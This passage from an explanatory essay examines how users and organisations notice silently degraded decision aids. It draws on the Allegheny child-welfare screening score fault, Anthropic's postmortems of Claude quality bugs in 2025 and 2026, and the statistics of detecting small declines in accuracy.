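The survey took place while the fault was active, and it shows that users can notice suspect scores without identifying the fault behind them. Thirteen of the 18 screeners said they occasionally saw a score that seemed inaccurate, and another two said they saw one more often. Nine said they would tell a supervisor, and one contacted the technology staff. Yet the fault lasted another two years. Many of the screeners' complaints were about flaws that a sound version would also have had, such as ignoring the help a family was already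 receiving. The fault also seems to have been there from the launch, so they had no better version to compare it with.

### Claude's bad month

Users of Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, could remember a better version. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Began | Fix or reversal | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
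| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | August 5 | From September 4 | Worse answers from the Sonnet 4 model |
| Wrong settings on some servers | August 25 | September 2 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
| A hidden software bug in how Claude chose its next word | August 25 | September 4 to 12 | The likeliest next word sometimes dropped out |

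The misrouting at first affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual level of complaints. It opened an investigation only when the reports became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Even then, it didn't immediately connect a jump in complaints on August 29 with that day's traffic change. Its own tests hadn't detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the three faults produced different symptoms on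 different systems. With the word-choice bug, the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

The complaints show that some people noticed bad answers, but an individual user could hardly have known that Claude had got worse. Suppose 10% of its answers are normally bad, but 50% are bad when a request is misrouted. Misrouting 0.8% of requests would then raise the share of bad answers from 10% to 10.3%. A perfect observer would need a random sample of about 53,000 answers to detect this. At the peak misrouting rate of 16%, about 154 answers would be enough, but that rate was for a single hour.

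Bad answers came in clusters, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up messages were likely to go there too. An unlucky user could get a run of bad answers while most users got none. If half of the answers in a conversation were bad instead of a tenth, a perfect observer could detect the difference after about six answers. A user in that conversation would have good reason to complain, but couldn't tell whether Claude had changed for everyone or was struggling with one difficult task.

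One user's blog post, *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), shows that a user can notice a problem without being able to identify its cause. Its author complained that Opus 4.1 had lost track of a long document, and suspected that Anthropic might have deliberately lowered quality to cope with demand. Anthropic says it never does this. It did find that incorrect server settings had affected Opus 4.1 for a few days in August, but the symptoms it describes, stray characters and faulty code, don't match the complaint. The author may have run into an ordinary weakness of the model or another fault. Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*, notes that Anthropic had already reported a separate problem that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

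### What pooled complaints can detect

A company that receives reports from many users can detect a decline too small for any one of them to measure. But it needs to know how many complaints are normal, and complaints aren't independent observations. People may complain because they have read other complaints, or because they are annoyed about something else, such as new usage limits. Even a clear rise in complaints therefore doesn't reveal its cause.

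In spring 2026, users complained about Claude Code for weeks. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three changes. On March 4, the company reduced how much Claude reasoned by default, but it told users, so this change wasn't covert. On March 26, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in any session that had been idle for more than an hour, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On April 16, it instructed Claude to keep its messages short, which made Claude's code worse.

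InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that users' symptoms varied widely depending on when they used the program and which features they relied on. Anthropic's staff and tests didn't reproduce the problems at first. Many employees were using a different version from the public one, and two unrelated experiments helped hide the memory bug. The company took more than a week to find that bug's cause and credits users who sent specific, reproducible examples. Such examples are more useful than a count of complaints because engineers can run them on the old and new versions and compare the results.

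The instruction to keep messages short had passed several weeks of testing. One test in a later, broader set showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. If an aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 87%, a perfect observer needs about 650 cases to detect the change, far more than most people would work through in four days.

Some users were certain something was wrong. According to Fortune (2026), a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". But LeadDev's *How Anthropic’s silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) reports that users assumed they were at fault, much as chess players with a bad adviser lost confidence in themselves. People who blame themselves are unlikely to report a problem, so complaint counts will tend to miss them.

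### How far the laboratory results carry over

The Allegheny screeners seem to have done better than most participants in the experiments. A likely reason is that they could hear the caller and look up the correct records, while a mammogram reader has only the X-ray. But access to good evidence isn't enough, since Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them and still missed events that their aid didn't flag.

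The order of work probably helped, because screeners questioned the caller and entered the details before the program produced a score. Before the program was introduced, they typically spent 25 to 35 minutes on each report. Some told the surveyors they had made up their minds before they ran the score. Kunar's volunteers also missed fewer cancers when they searched each image before seeing the aid's marks.

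Experience made less difference than the researchers had expected. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested that the screeners coped well because many had learned the job without a score. Cheng and Chouldechova tested this by comparing long-serving screeners with those hired after the launch and with temporary staff. On reports without a displayed flag, an understated score was associated with a chance of investigation 14 or 15 percentage points higher in all three groups. Studies of clinicians given planted errors similarly found that experience protected them only partly, if at all.

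The stakes were also much higher than in an experiment with archived cases or simulated ships. A screener who wrongly dismisses a report may leave a child in danger, which could explain why the screeners resisted low scores more than high ones. But they also had better information than most participants in experiments, so their results can't show how much the stakes mattered.

People in experiments usually work alone, so laboratory results could underestimate how quickly a large group of users would detect a fault. Allegheny suggests that relying on this is unsafe, since the screeners' doubts did not end the fault quickly. If each screener reports a strange score to a supervisor but nobody compiles the reports, the group learns little more than each screener does alone. The county later concluded that its checks had been inadequate and began building software to flag unexpected changes in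 the program's inputs.

Nobody controlled which cases went wrong in either organization. No comparison group judged the same Allegheny reports without a score, and Anthropic didn't measure how much worse its users' work became. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how much harm a faulty aid causes, though the systems in real use tell us more about what people do when the consequences are real.

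Published cases probably make detection look easier than it is, because they include only faults that someone eventually found and disclosed. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that technical problems like Allegheny's are not uncommon, but organizations are seldom open about them.
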